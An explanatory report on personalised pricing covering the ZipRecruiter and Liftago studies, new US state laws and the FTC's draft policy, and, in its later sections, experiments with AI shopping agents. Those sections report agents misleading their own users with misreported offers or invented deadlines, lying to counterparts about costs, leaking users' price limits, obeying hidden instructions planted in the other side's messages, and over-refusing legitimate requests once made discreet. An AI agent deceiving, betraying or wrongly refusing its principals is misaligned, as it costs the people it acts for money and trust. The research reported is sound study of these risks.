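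Without a limit, personal prices raised profit by 19% and lowered the customers' total gain by 25%, even though 63% of customers got a price below $327. In dollars, customers lost about three times as much as the company gained. Better forecasts can reduce total surplus in practice, although they never did in the worked example earlier in this reference. If a model overestimates what a customer would pay, the resulting price may drive the customer away, and then both sides lose. With the $499 limit, profit still rose by 8%, and the customers' total gain fell by only 2%.

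Dubé and Misra also tried restricting the data. They sorted the customers' answers into six groups, such as location and job benefits, and simulated prices based on 62 combinations of these. Every combination left customers as a whole worse off than the best uniform price, although Bergemann and colleagues had proved that some way of sorting buyers would make them better off. Using less data did not always reduce the harm, since customers did 1.4% better with all six groups of answers than with one set of three.

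The finding that 63% of customers would pay less depends heavily on comparing personal prices with a uniform price of $327, which ZipRecruiter never adopted. Before the experiments it charged $99, and no customer's personal price was lower than that. Soon after the first experiment it raised its standard price to $249. The median personal price was $277, so most customers would have paid more under personal pricing than under the new standard price. Personal prices of up to $499 would have lowered customers' total gain by 11% compared with charging everyone $249.

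### Cab rides in Prague

The most comparable study of consumers concerns Liftago, an app for licensed taxis in Prague. When a passenger requests a ride, nearby drivers bid for it. She sees each driver's price and waiting time, and picks one or declines them all. If she regularly pays extra for a car that arrives in three minutes instead of ten, the company can learn what her time is worth to her.

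Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, used 1.9 million requests to estimate how sensitive individual passengers were to price and waiting. On average, passengers would pay $13.21 to avoid an hour's wait, and the top quarter would pay about 3.5 times as much as the bottom quarter. Buchholz and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Liftago set the prices itself, which it never did, first without using passengers' histories and then with them. The money amounts below are totals for evening rides on the most common route.

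| | Drivers bid | Liftago sets prices without histories | Liftago personalises prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that lead to a ride | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 |
| Passengers' gain | $1,109,000 | $739,000 | $722,000 |
| Drivers' profit | $1,093,000 | $259,000 | $293,000 |
| Liftago's profit | $417,000 | $1,171,000 | $1,262,000 |

Once Liftago sets the prices, passengers as a group lose only about 2% when it adds a forecast of each passenger's choices, while Liftago and the drivers gain and more people get a ride. Even so, 62.5% of passengers are better off. The gain nearly triples for those most sensitive to both price and waiting, and halves for those least sensitive to either.

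Passengers lose far more, about a third of their gain, when Liftago sets prices itself instead of letting drivers bid. It can do this without personal data, so a rule against personalised prices would not prevent the larger loss, at least in this market.

Liftago could also charge everyone more for a car that arrives sooner, without looking at anyone's history. Passengers in a hurry would then choose to pay more, and patient ones would save money by waiting. In the simulation, this left passengers 1.7% better off than when Liftago ignored waiting times, but raised Liftago's profit by only 0.7%, compared with 7.8% for full personalisation. A platform that already has passengers' histories would therefore have a strong reason to use them.

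### Discounts for people with less to spend

The industry defends personalised pricing by arguing that it mostly means discounts. The CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, argues that shops offer lower prices to people who would otherwise buy elsewhere, and that these people often have lower incomes. On this view, a uniform price makes poorer shoppers pay more so that richer ones can pay less.

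Critics think the forecasts will mostly push prices up. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Statement From Groundwork’s Lindsay Owens on FTC’s Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026), the think tank's chief executive said that companies use the technology to charge each person the most she is willing to pay.

The two pricing studies partly support the industry. In both, more than 60% of buyers did better under personal prices than under the most profitable uniform price. At ZipRecruiter, small companies hiring part-time staff were the most likely to get a lower price, while larger ones offering generous benefits tended to pay more. Personal prices can also be judged differently if society puts more weight on a dollar for a customer who gains little than on a dollar for one who gains a lot. On one measure that weights dollars this way, Dubé and Misra found that personal prices without a limit raised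 customers' welfare by 1.2%.

Owens's description also goes well beyond what the ZipRecruiter model could do. Even with all the customers' answers, the model's forecasts were so imprecise that its personal prices earned only 30% of what the company would have made by knowing exactly what each customer would pay.

But buyers as a group lost in both studies, which is the critics' main concern. Neither study measured shoppers' incomes, so neither shows that the savings go to poorer people. A small company may have wealthy owners. The hurried parent in the FTC's example may be poor and still not compare prices, and someone who can reach only one shop because they have no car may also be poor. A forecast of choice picks out people who will accept a high price, whether because they have plenty of money or because they have no good alternative.

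A shopper also can't easily tell whether a discount has saved her anything. During the Instacart tests, every volunteer at one Washington store saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. A seller that personalises its prices can raise the list price and then give most people a discount, so customers who get one may still pay more than they would if the seller charged everyone the same price.

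Competition could make the results better for shoppers. Liftago was by far the largest ride-hailing platform in Prague, and ZipRecruiter's managers did not expect rivals to react to its prices. In the model by Rhodes and Zhou, buyers as a group can gain from personalised pricing when nearly everyone buys and rival sellers have the same data. Nearly everyone buys groceries, but not every supermarket has Instacart's customer data. The number of rivals may also fall, since DoorDash plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*.

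## Laws on prices set from personal data

American lawmakers who object to personalised pricing can require sellers to disclose it, or they can ban it. New York began by requiring disclosure. Since 10 November 2025, a business that sets a shopper's price using an algorithm and her personal data has had to display this notice with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". If a business omits the notice, the state's attorney general sends a letter giving it time to comply. After that, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Insurers and financial institutions are exempt.

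The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make businesses speak. The federation lost in a federal trial court in New York, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). Other states can now copy the required sentence with more confidence, though the ruling doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

The label would not have exposed Instacart's price tests if, as the company said, they used no personal data.

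### What a label lets a buyer do

Suppose a shopper sees eggs for $4.80 with the disclosure New York requires underneath. She learns that the shop used her personal data to set the price, but not which data, whether they raised or lowered it, or what other people pay. She can try another shop, open a private browser window or go without eggs, but she can't tell whether any of these is worth the trouble.

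A shopper could do more if she knew which data a shop had used to set her price. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, Smalley (2026) recounts that a San Francisco news outlet changed its browser's location in 2025 and found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when the browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. A traveller who knew that her location affected the price could run the same test in a few minutes.

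From July 2027, Connecticut will require a different label on some online prices, "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A buyer who reads it at least learns that she is paying more, but not how much more. Neither state requires the seller to show what other people pay. If the shop had to add that its customers paid an average of $4.30 for the eggs that week, she would know roughly how much she could save by shopping elsewhere.

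A label can also discourage sellers from personalising prices if enough buyers refuse to pay a price that carries one. In ZipRecruiter's second experiment, personal prices earned 10% more than a uniform $249. That advantage would have disappeared if a label had driven away about 9% of the buyers who accepted a personal price, assuming those buyers had been paying the average. In the worked example, the seller with an exact forecast earned twice as much as at a uniform price, so it would keep personalising until half its buyers left. A label is therefore most likely to deter sellers whose forecasts are poor. It also works less well if every large shop displays the same label, because buyers then have no better alternative.

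### The FTC's draft policy

In a policy statement proposed on 19 August 2026, the FTC asks sellers for more detail than New York does. The agency acknowledges in the draft that Congress has not empowered it to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances (InfoLawGroup, *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, 2026). It relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. According to the FTC, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argues that shoppers expect a listed price to be the one everyone sees, "not the retailer's estimate of how much they are willing to pay". On this theory, a seller that personalises a price without telling the buyer may be deceiving her.

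Under the FTC's draft policy statement, a seller should disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used. In the FTC's examples, described in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), a shop could tell a buyer that it estimated her willingness to pay from her earlier purchases through the same account. Calling the price "specially selected" could mislead her, as could letting her think that a price raised because of her income is a loyalty discount. The draft also covers personalised discounts and coupons (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, 2026).

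The duty to disclose depends on what buyers reasonably expect. The FTC distinguishes ordinary shops from markets where individual prices are normal, such as insurance, credit and surge pricing for rides, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). The draft therefore offers little protection to the driver whose insurer expects her to stay. The theory could also weaken over time if personalised prices became common in supermarkets, because fewer shoppers would expect uniform prices and it would be harder to argue that a seller who didn't disclose them had deceived anyone.

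The FTC's commissioners approved the proposed policy statement on personalized pricing 2–0 and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). They do not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. A final statement would not be a new law, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of an existing one. But many state consumer laws rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act to define unfair or deceptive conduct, and consumers can generally sue under those state laws, so the statement's wording could affect private lawsuits.

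Some advocates want the FTC to do more than require disclosure. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the Center for American Progress calls for limits on harmful uses of personal data and more consumer control over how sellers use that data to set prices.

### Bans in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey

Three states passed bans in 2026. The table draws mainly on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

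| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Sales covered | Untaxed food from large food shops and delivery services | Sales by retailers and delivery services | Groceries, including cleaning and beauty products and pet food |
| What the law forbids | Using personal data to set a higher price for one consumer | Setting a customised price for a person or group from data collected through technology | Using personal data to set or vary prices, including through software that recommends them |
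| Main exceptions | Promotions, loyalty schemes, offers to keep customers, differences in cost or local demand | Specified discounts, loyalty schemes, offers to win or keep customers, differences in cost or market | Discounts with published criteria, loyalty discounts, differences in cost |
| Who may sue | Attorney general | Apparently not consumers | Attorney general and consumers |

Connecticut's label is for businesses that the ban doesn't cover, such as an online seller of services.

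Maryland's ban is the narrowest. An earlier version would have extended part of it to prices for a "group of consumers", but legislators dropped those words. A shop that charged all its regular customers more for eggs might argue that the price was not specific to any one of them. But each regular would be paying more because of her own purchase record, and a court might decide that this makes the price specific to her. Maryland's attorney general must also give a business 45 days to fix a violation, and cannot act on the violation if the business fixes it in time. A shop could therefore overcharge people until the state noticed, then stop without paying a penalty.

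Lent and colleagues describe New Jersey's law as the first in any state to let consumers sue over personalised pricing, which implies that Connecticut's earlier law does not. A New Jersey shopper may be able to recover three times her losses, but she first has to suspect that someone else paid less, which her receipt doesn't show. On Instacart, it took screenshots from nearly 200 people to reveal the pattern of differing prices.

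### New York's One Fair Price Act

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed a much broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, to replace the disclosure law. The act would bar sellers from using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, apart from certain discounts. It covers almost any good or service that people buy for personal or household use, so it would not protect a business paying for ZipRecruiter. If the attorney general sued, a seller could have to pay up to $5,000 for its first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and courts could order compensation for buyers.

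Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by 13 November, when Smalley reported on it. She has until 31 December to act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). If she signs, the ban will take effect 180 days later.

Governor Hochul could also sign New York's surveillance pricing bill in return for changes. The state's governors can agree with lawmakers to approve a bill now and amend it the following year, and Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that Hochul did this with at least five other bills in November. The American Economic Liberties Project (2026), in *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction*, asks her to restore consumers' right to sue, which legislators removed before the vote. Business groups want the changes to include a wider exemption for discounts.

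The bill would also cover companies that supply the data. Nobody doing business in New York could collect, sell or share personal data "for the purpose of facilitating surveillance pricing". A data broker could be liable for selling a shop the records behind its personal prices, even if the broker never set a price. Liability would depend largely on proving the purpose, since a broker could say it sold the same profile for advertising.

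Two exemptions cover many of the forecasts described earlier. The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) exempts anyone subject to the state's insurance law. It also generally exempts a supplier working for an exempt business, unless the supplier recklessly disregards that business's prohibited conduct. A firm that sold an insurer a forecast of which drivers would stay would therefore probably escape the ban, leaving insurance regulators to protect loyal drivers.

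For credit, the exemption covers prices based "in whole or in part" on an evaluation of creditworthiness. An estimate of the highest interest rate a borrower would accept does not evaluate creditworthiness. But nearly every loan price is based partly on such an evaluation, so a lender that also used the estimate could argue that the whole price was exempt.

New York City's council voted separately, 44–5 on 12 November, for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. It cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company who said the company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Seattle enacted a ban in October. Smalley notes that there is limited public evidence of how widely companies use personalised pricing.

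### Raising the list price and personalising the discount

All of these bans allow some discounts, which gives sellers a way round them. In the worked example, the best uniform price was 60, and a seller that could sort buyers into three groups charged them 40, 60 and 80. The seller could get the same result by listing the product at 80 and sending discounts of 20 and 40 to the two groups that would pay less. Nobody would pay more than the list price, but the group without a discount would pay 80 instead of the uniform price of 60.

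Maryland's law seems to permit this, because the seller uses personal data only to lower prices and the law exempts promotions. In Connecticut, a retailer would have to fit its offers into one of the listed exceptions, but these include offers meant to keep customers. The Connecticut label wouldn't help customers either, because a discounted price doesn't need one and the list price of 80 is the same for everybody.

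New Jersey makes the scheme harder to run by requiring the seller to publish the conditions for a discount and give it to everyone who meets them. The seller therefore can't send coupons according to a secret score. If it offers 40 off to anybody who hasn't bought for three months, some customers who would have paid 80 will wait to get the discount. The scheme becomes less profitable as qualifying gets easier.

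The New York bill has a similar rule and also limits the data a discount can be based on. A shop may use a customer's past purchases from it, but may not combine those records with other data, such as her browsing or a data broker's file. An online marketplace generally may not use a customer's purchases from one seller to set a discount on another seller's goods. The shop must have openly offered the list price for a reasonable time. In the example, a third of buyers pay 80, so the seller could probably meet that requirement.

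These limits would restrict the trade in forecasts more than forecasting itself. A shop could still use its own records of a customer's past choices, which were among the best predictors of the next ones in the studies described earlier.

The business groups argue that even this is too strict. In CCIA's *One Fair Price Act Trades Coalition Letter* (2026), they asked Hochul to exempt discounts and loyalty schemes entirely, arguing that no single definition could fit every legitimate programme. They quoted Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who vetoed a similar bill in June because it would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices". The Business Council of New York State (2026) objected that an earlier version of the bill would ban a coffee chain from offering bonus points to a latte drinker who bought three in a week. The version that passed may permit this if the chain publishes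 the terms and gives the offer to everyone who qualifies.

Polis had a point, because a ban on personalised discounts would prevent some that help both sides. In the worked example, both gained when the seller kept its price at 60 and offered 40 to people who wouldn't pay 60. But exempting all such discounts would also let the seller raise its list price to 80, which left buyers worse off as a group. The business groups say they oppose using people's data to charge them "a higher price than they would otherwise pay". To enforce a ban on this, a regulator would have to know what the seller would have charged without the data, and none of these laws requires the seller to show that. Britain's rule on insurance renewals avoids the problem by using the price for new customers as its benchmark.

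## AI shopping agents that reveal what their user would pay

The new pricing laws restrict how sellers use data about a shopper. But if she sends an AI agent to bargain for her, the seller may learn from the agent the most she would pay, without buying any data.

A shopping agent needs to know the most its user, or principal, would pay. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would go up to $1,000 if she had to. Without the second figure, her agent can't tell whether to accept $800 or walk away. But a seller that learned her limit could hold out for nearly $1,000, so she has to trust her agent not to reveal it.

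### Agents that state the limit

An agent can tell the other side its user's limit directly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman selling a used car who asks $15,000 and privately tells her agent she would take $12,000. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent tells them $12,000. It then adds that she seems "pretty motivated", which names no figure but still weakens her position. Li and Shi tried to make agents more discreet through instructions and further training, but with both methods, agents that leaked less also refused more of their users' legitimate requests, such as summarising the user's own notes.

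*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on tasks such as disputing a refund or selling a bicycle. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed its user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. When the other side's message contained a hidden instruction to reveal identity details or accept the offer, the models obeyed in 5% to 57% of cases.

Liu used a simple agent that followed fixed rules to measure how much a user loses when the agent reveals their limit. The agent averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal at the user's limit and 1 is the best deal available. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the average fell to 0, because Liu had programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit once it knew it. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

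### Headphones bought from a description

An agent can also reveal a spending limit it was never told. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) ran 720 simulated purchases of wireless headphones. One copy of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted for the buyer, and a second played a shop assistant with five products priced from $49.99 to $399.99. A third then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

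In half the purchases, Alavi and Nozari gave the buyer's agent a budget of $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500, with strict instructions to keep it secret. In the other half, they gave it a description of a person instead. They wrote six descriptions, one to suggest each budget. The $50 buyer was a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and the $500 buyer was an audiophile who had spent thousands on a home listening setup. Each half included 60 purchases per budget.

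| Intended limit | Average estimate, agent had a description | Average estimate, agent had a secret number |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

When the agent had a description, the estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar of intended limit, compared with $0.21 when it had a secret number. The estimate was within 25% of the intended limit in 58% of purchases made from a description and 36% of those made with a secret number.

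Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence", meaning that the agent shops as the described person would. In one conversation, the student's agent questioned whether going from $50 to $90 made sense. The audiophile's agent asked technical questions and did not object to a price of $399.99. Neither agent broke an instruction, so telling them to keep secrets would not have stopped the leak.

The result largely held up in two checks. The slope fell from 1.00 to 0.85 when Alavi and Nozari removed all financial language from the descriptions, and was 0.93 when they instead deleted clues to the buyer's identity from the finished conversations. They conclude that the agent reveals the information through how it shops, not through what it says about its user. But the edited conversations still contained remarks such as a request for something "reasonably priced", so the second check did not separate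 behaviour from talk about money.

The model's estimates also depended on prices. With all dollar amounts deleted, it still ranked the six buyers correctly on average, but it put the audiophile's limit at $1,390. A real seller wouldn't have this problem because it would know its own prices.

### No real buyer's limit

Alavi and Nozari invented the spending limits in this experiment, $50 for the student and $200 for the travelling consultant, then measured whether the model could recover them. The model may have succeeded because it makes the same assumptions about students and consultants as they do. A real student might save for months to buy $300 headphones. If her agent shopped as though she were a typical poor student, the seller would underestimate her limit, but she might also end up with the wrong headphones.

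In further tests, the estimates varied widely with the wording of the buyer's description. Alavi and Nozari wrote three descriptions for the $300 level, and the average estimate was $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer. Because there is no true limit to check these estimates against, it is impossible to say whether the model misread the buyers or the descriptions suggested different limits.

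Using one model for every role may also have helped, since a model may be good at recognizing patterns in its own behavior. Alavi and Nozari expect other models to behave similarly, for theoretical reasons, but did not test any. They also did not test an agent given both a description and a secret budget, though many shoppers would probably provide both.

A seller couldn't simply charge the estimate either, because the average estimate was above the intended limit at all six levels. A shop that asked the consultant for $260 would lose a sale it could have made at $200. The simulated shop sold from a fixed price list with discounts of up to 10%, so no buyer paid more because of an estimate. The estimates would be more useful for the product rankings and targeted discounts described earlier.

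The experiment does show that an agent can pass on much of what its user told it without quoting any of it. Alavi and Nozari suggest three defences, none of them tested:

- An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request before the shop's agent sees it.
- The agent could present a different persona in each session.
- A service could pool many buyers so that no seller could link a conversation to one person.

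Each makes the shopping less personal. The first would hide that a buyer is a consultant who flies every week, but a request for lossless sound would still mark someone as an audiophile. Alavi and Nozari also argue that privacy rules about particular data fields can't cover this kind of leak, because no field contains the buyer's limit. A ban on using any personal data to set prices might cover it, if a court counted the conversation as personal data.

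### How a series of offers gives away a limit

An agent's offers can reveal its user's spending limit even if the agents exchange only numbers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium and may spend up to $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The first increase is $250 and the second is $100, or 40% as much. If each later increase were also 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017, which the insurer can calculate without knowing anything else about Alice.

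Developers already test how well agents can infer the other side's price limit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instructs a buyer's agent to infer the seller's hidden limit from the seller's language and price moves, and never to reveal the buyer's own limit. *PrefBench* (2026) tests seller agents against buyers whose willingness to pay is hidden.

An agent's replies to offers can also reveal what its user would pay. In the contest between language models described earlier, Bergemann and colleagues found that the successful strategies used a sequence of offers to separate buyers who would pay more from those who would pay less. A seller that asks $90, then $70, then $50 learns something about the buyer's limit each time the buyer's agent refuses.

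Rani's simulated agent follows a fixed rule:

offer in round t = opening + (limit − opening) × (t / T)^a

Here T is the last round, and a controls how fast the agent concedes. If the agent opens at $2,000 with a limit of $3,000, ten rounds and a = 1, it offers $2,500 in round 5. An observer who knows the rule can tell that the agent is halfway to its limit, so the limit must be $3,000.

The proposed defence adds a random amount to each offer. The amount averages zero, and its typical size (its standard deviation) is

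s × (1 − t / T)^b

where s sets the largest typical size and b how quickly the noise fades. The offers are therefore most erratic early on and settle down as a deal approaches. A cap stops the agent from offering more than its limit.

### What the noise costs

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of model to guess each limit from the offers. A guess counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true limit on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing the middle of the scale would be right about 10% of the time.

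| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, gradient-boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Correct guesses, random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Correct guesses, neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Final price as a share of the limit | 89.0% | 90.8% |

The noise cut correct guesses by about half, but the share of negotiations that failed rose from 3.0% to 9.6%, and negotiations took 43% longer.

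The last row of the table, the price as a share of the buyer's limit, also rises, which costs the buyer money. If her limit is $3,000, she would pay $2,724 instead of $2,670, so her gain would fall from $330 to $276. Rani calls this share "Nash surplus" and treats its rise as a small improvement. With the strongest noise that Rani tested, correct guesses fell to 26.5%, but the price rose to 95.4% of the limit, which would leave her only $138. This may be because sellers accept offers that are randomly high and refuse those that are randomly low.

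The simulation can't show whether the noise is worth this drawback, because the observer never used its guess to demand a higher price. To measure how much the noise saves buyers, a researcher would have to let the seller act on its guesses and compare what buyers pay with and without the noise.

The three observers had learned from offers without noise, so Rani also tried one that adapted to the new pattern. It guessed correctly 34.1% of the time, barely better than the ordinary neural network. Rani takes this as evidence that the defence is robust, but the random forest, which had not adapted, was right 40.2% of the time, so the adaptive observer was probably not a very demanding test.

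All the data were synthetic. Without noise, the agents followed the formula exactly, so the observers were learning to reverse a fixed rule. A language model's offers would vary more and might be harder to read, but its wording would also reveal information. The mathematical privacy guarantee also has a gap, because it assumes that the cap on offers is public, whereas the simulations capped them at the private limit. If several offers stop at exactly $3,000, they reveal that limit. Rani also warns that a counterparty may learn more by comparing several negotiations with the same agent, as an insurer could at each renewal.

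### Encrypting the limit or leaving it with the user

Another defence is to encrypt the limit. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system that keeps the agent and its user's financial details on her own device. Before bargaining starts, the two agents run an encrypted calculation that shows only whether the buyer's maximum is at least as high as the seller's minimum. They bargain only if it is, and each offer then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the offer is within the agent's permitted range without revealing the range.

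This stops the seller from reading the limit directly, but a seller that could repeat the first check with false minimums could find it by trial and error. Each answer would halve the possible range, so ten checks would narrow a range of $1,000 to about $1. The system would therefore need to restrict how often a seller can ask. Roy and Singh also acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem of inference from behaviour, so Alice's three offers would still reveal her limit.

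The user could instead keep the limit to herself and have the agent consult her. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 11,200 simulated negotiations. The agent either had the user's private information in its instructions or had to ask a user, played by another language model, who also had to approve the final deal. Agents that could consult a user won 13.7% higher payouts on average. The advantage disappeared when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

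Those agents also made false or misleading statements to the other side, or committed related offences, about twice as often. In 14.3% of games they misled or pressured their own users, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline. Pan and colleagues did not measure whether consulting the user reduced leaks. Consulting her would do little to prevent leaks if she told the agent her limit at the start, and an agent that asked about every offer would save her less time.

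### What models do when they know the limit

How much a leak costs the user depends partly on how the other side's model uses the information. Erdogan and colleagues had ten models bargain over a single item, with each model playing both buyer and seller. They told every agent to maximise its own gain, with no reward for fairness. In one version, the agents learned only that some price would benefit both, which is also what Roy and Singh's encrypted check reveals. In another, each side saw the other's exact price limit.

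Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from 0 to 1:

score = 4 × buyer's gain × seller's gain / (total gain)²

An equal split scores 1, a 75–25 split 0.75 and a 95–5 split 0.19. A failed negotiation scores 0. These are the average scores they highlight when agents could exchange up to six messages:

| Model | Knew only that a deal was possible | Knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
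| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Seven of the ten models scored higher when both sides knew both limits. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 scored lower. Grok's agents agreed every time when they knew both limits, compared with 80% of the time when they knew only that a deal was possible, but their score fell because they divided the gain far less evenly.

The side that opened the six-message negotiation also made the last offer, so a self-interested agent that knew the other side's limit could hold out for nearly all the gain from the deal. Grok 4.7 often did this, and its sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer opened. Claude Opus 5.5 split the gain much more evenly, with an average score of 0.92 among the deals it reached. But a buyer can't count on facing such a model, because the seller chooses its own model.

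Both sides learned each other's limits, so these scores don't show what a forecast sold to only one side would do. An appendix covers that case, with one agent seeing both limits while the other knew only its own and didn't know that its opponent had seen more. When the seller made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, informed sellers gained more than sellers who knew only that a deal was possible, in all ten models. When the buyer made the single offer, informed sellers gained the same or less in nine of the ten. A seller that can only accept or refuse has little use for the buyer's limit. Most shops set the price, so the first arrangement is closer to an ordinary purchase.

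The comparison is flawed because the uninformed buyer also didn't know that a deal was possible. A separate auction experiment avoids this problem. Three buyers and three sellers submitted prices at the same time, and everyone knew how the participants ranked on their own side of the market. When only the sellers also saw the exact limits, they took a larger share of the gains in all four models tested. When only the buyers saw them, the sellers' share fell. But the experiment used only 15 small markets.

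Revealing both sides' limits to each other did not always save deals that would have failed if the limits were private. In the main auction experiment, it cut the gains achieved by Claude Opus 5.5's agents from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so trades that would have benefited both fell through. In the bargaining game, several models reached more deals when they knew both limits. The results may differ because agents could respond to a refusal when bargaining but had only one try in the auction.

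Agents can also lose deals by lying about their limits. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, which valued the item at 26.6, raised its offer to 26. The seller refused, again falsely claiming that the price was below its cost, even though both would have gained from the deal.

### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

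Most of these experiments used invented buyers and goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company, which develops Claude, gave 69 of its employees $100 each. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then bargained on the messaging platform Slack for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

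Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in the real market. Anthropic also ran three simulated markets at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, it randomly gave about half the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

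Some agents disclosed how much they could spend. The bike buyer's agent announced that it had "up to $100." The Opus agent selling the bike asked for about $75 and settled for $65, which fits Liu's observation that language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. But every participant had started with $100, so the announcement revealed little, and the buyer may not have been willing to pay that much for a broken bike. Anthropic also says it didn't make the market especially adversarial, and a company's sales agent would have more reason to push for a higher price.

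Participants did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard also made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews.

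## Whether being predicted reduces a person's autonomy

In August 2026, Owens (2026), the head of Groundwork Collaborative, told a US Senate subcommittee that personalised pricing "undermines consumer autonomy" and drives up the cost of everyday necessities. These are separate complaints, because a forecast can cost someone money without reducing her autonomy and might reduce it even when she saves money.

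People in this dispute use "autonomy" in two senses. One is governing oneself by one's own reasons. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes an autonomous person as someone who can weigh her options and act on reasons she endorses. She needn't reflect on every step, but she could roughly explain why she acted if asked. The other sense is not being subject to someone else's unchecked power. Philosophers usually call this freedom, and its best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. A well-treated servant may act on her own reasons and still lack this freedom if her employer could ruin her on a whim.

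Two hypothetical job applicants, Ana and Bea, apply to the same employer for the same job, which usually pays $60,000, and each gets an offer of $51,000. The employer picked Ana's figure at random, in a test of pay levels, and Bea's because a model forecast that she would accept it. Neither woman knows how the employer set her offer, and both accept. Each will earn $9,000 less than the job usually pays, so if Bea has lost more than Ana, the extra loss isn't financial.

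### Prediction by a friend

A person whose choices are predicted may lose something without losing any autonomy. A friend can be almost certain that a lifelong vegetarian won't order the steak, and nobody thinks the vegetarian is less free because of it. The choices that best express a person's values are often the easiest to predict.

Suppose the model also forecast that a third applicant, Cleo, would accept $51,000, but the employer never opened the file and made her that offer at random. Cleo is in the same position as Ana. Her forecast was a private prediction, which has no effect on events, rather than a public one, which can change them. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this distinction to the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who drew it in 1954.

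A friend who predicts what a vegetarian will order doesn't decide what is on the menu, but Bea's employer used the forecast of her choice to decide which options to offer her. An AI assistant that anticipates what its user intends is like the friend only as long as it doesn't share its forecast with the people she deals with.

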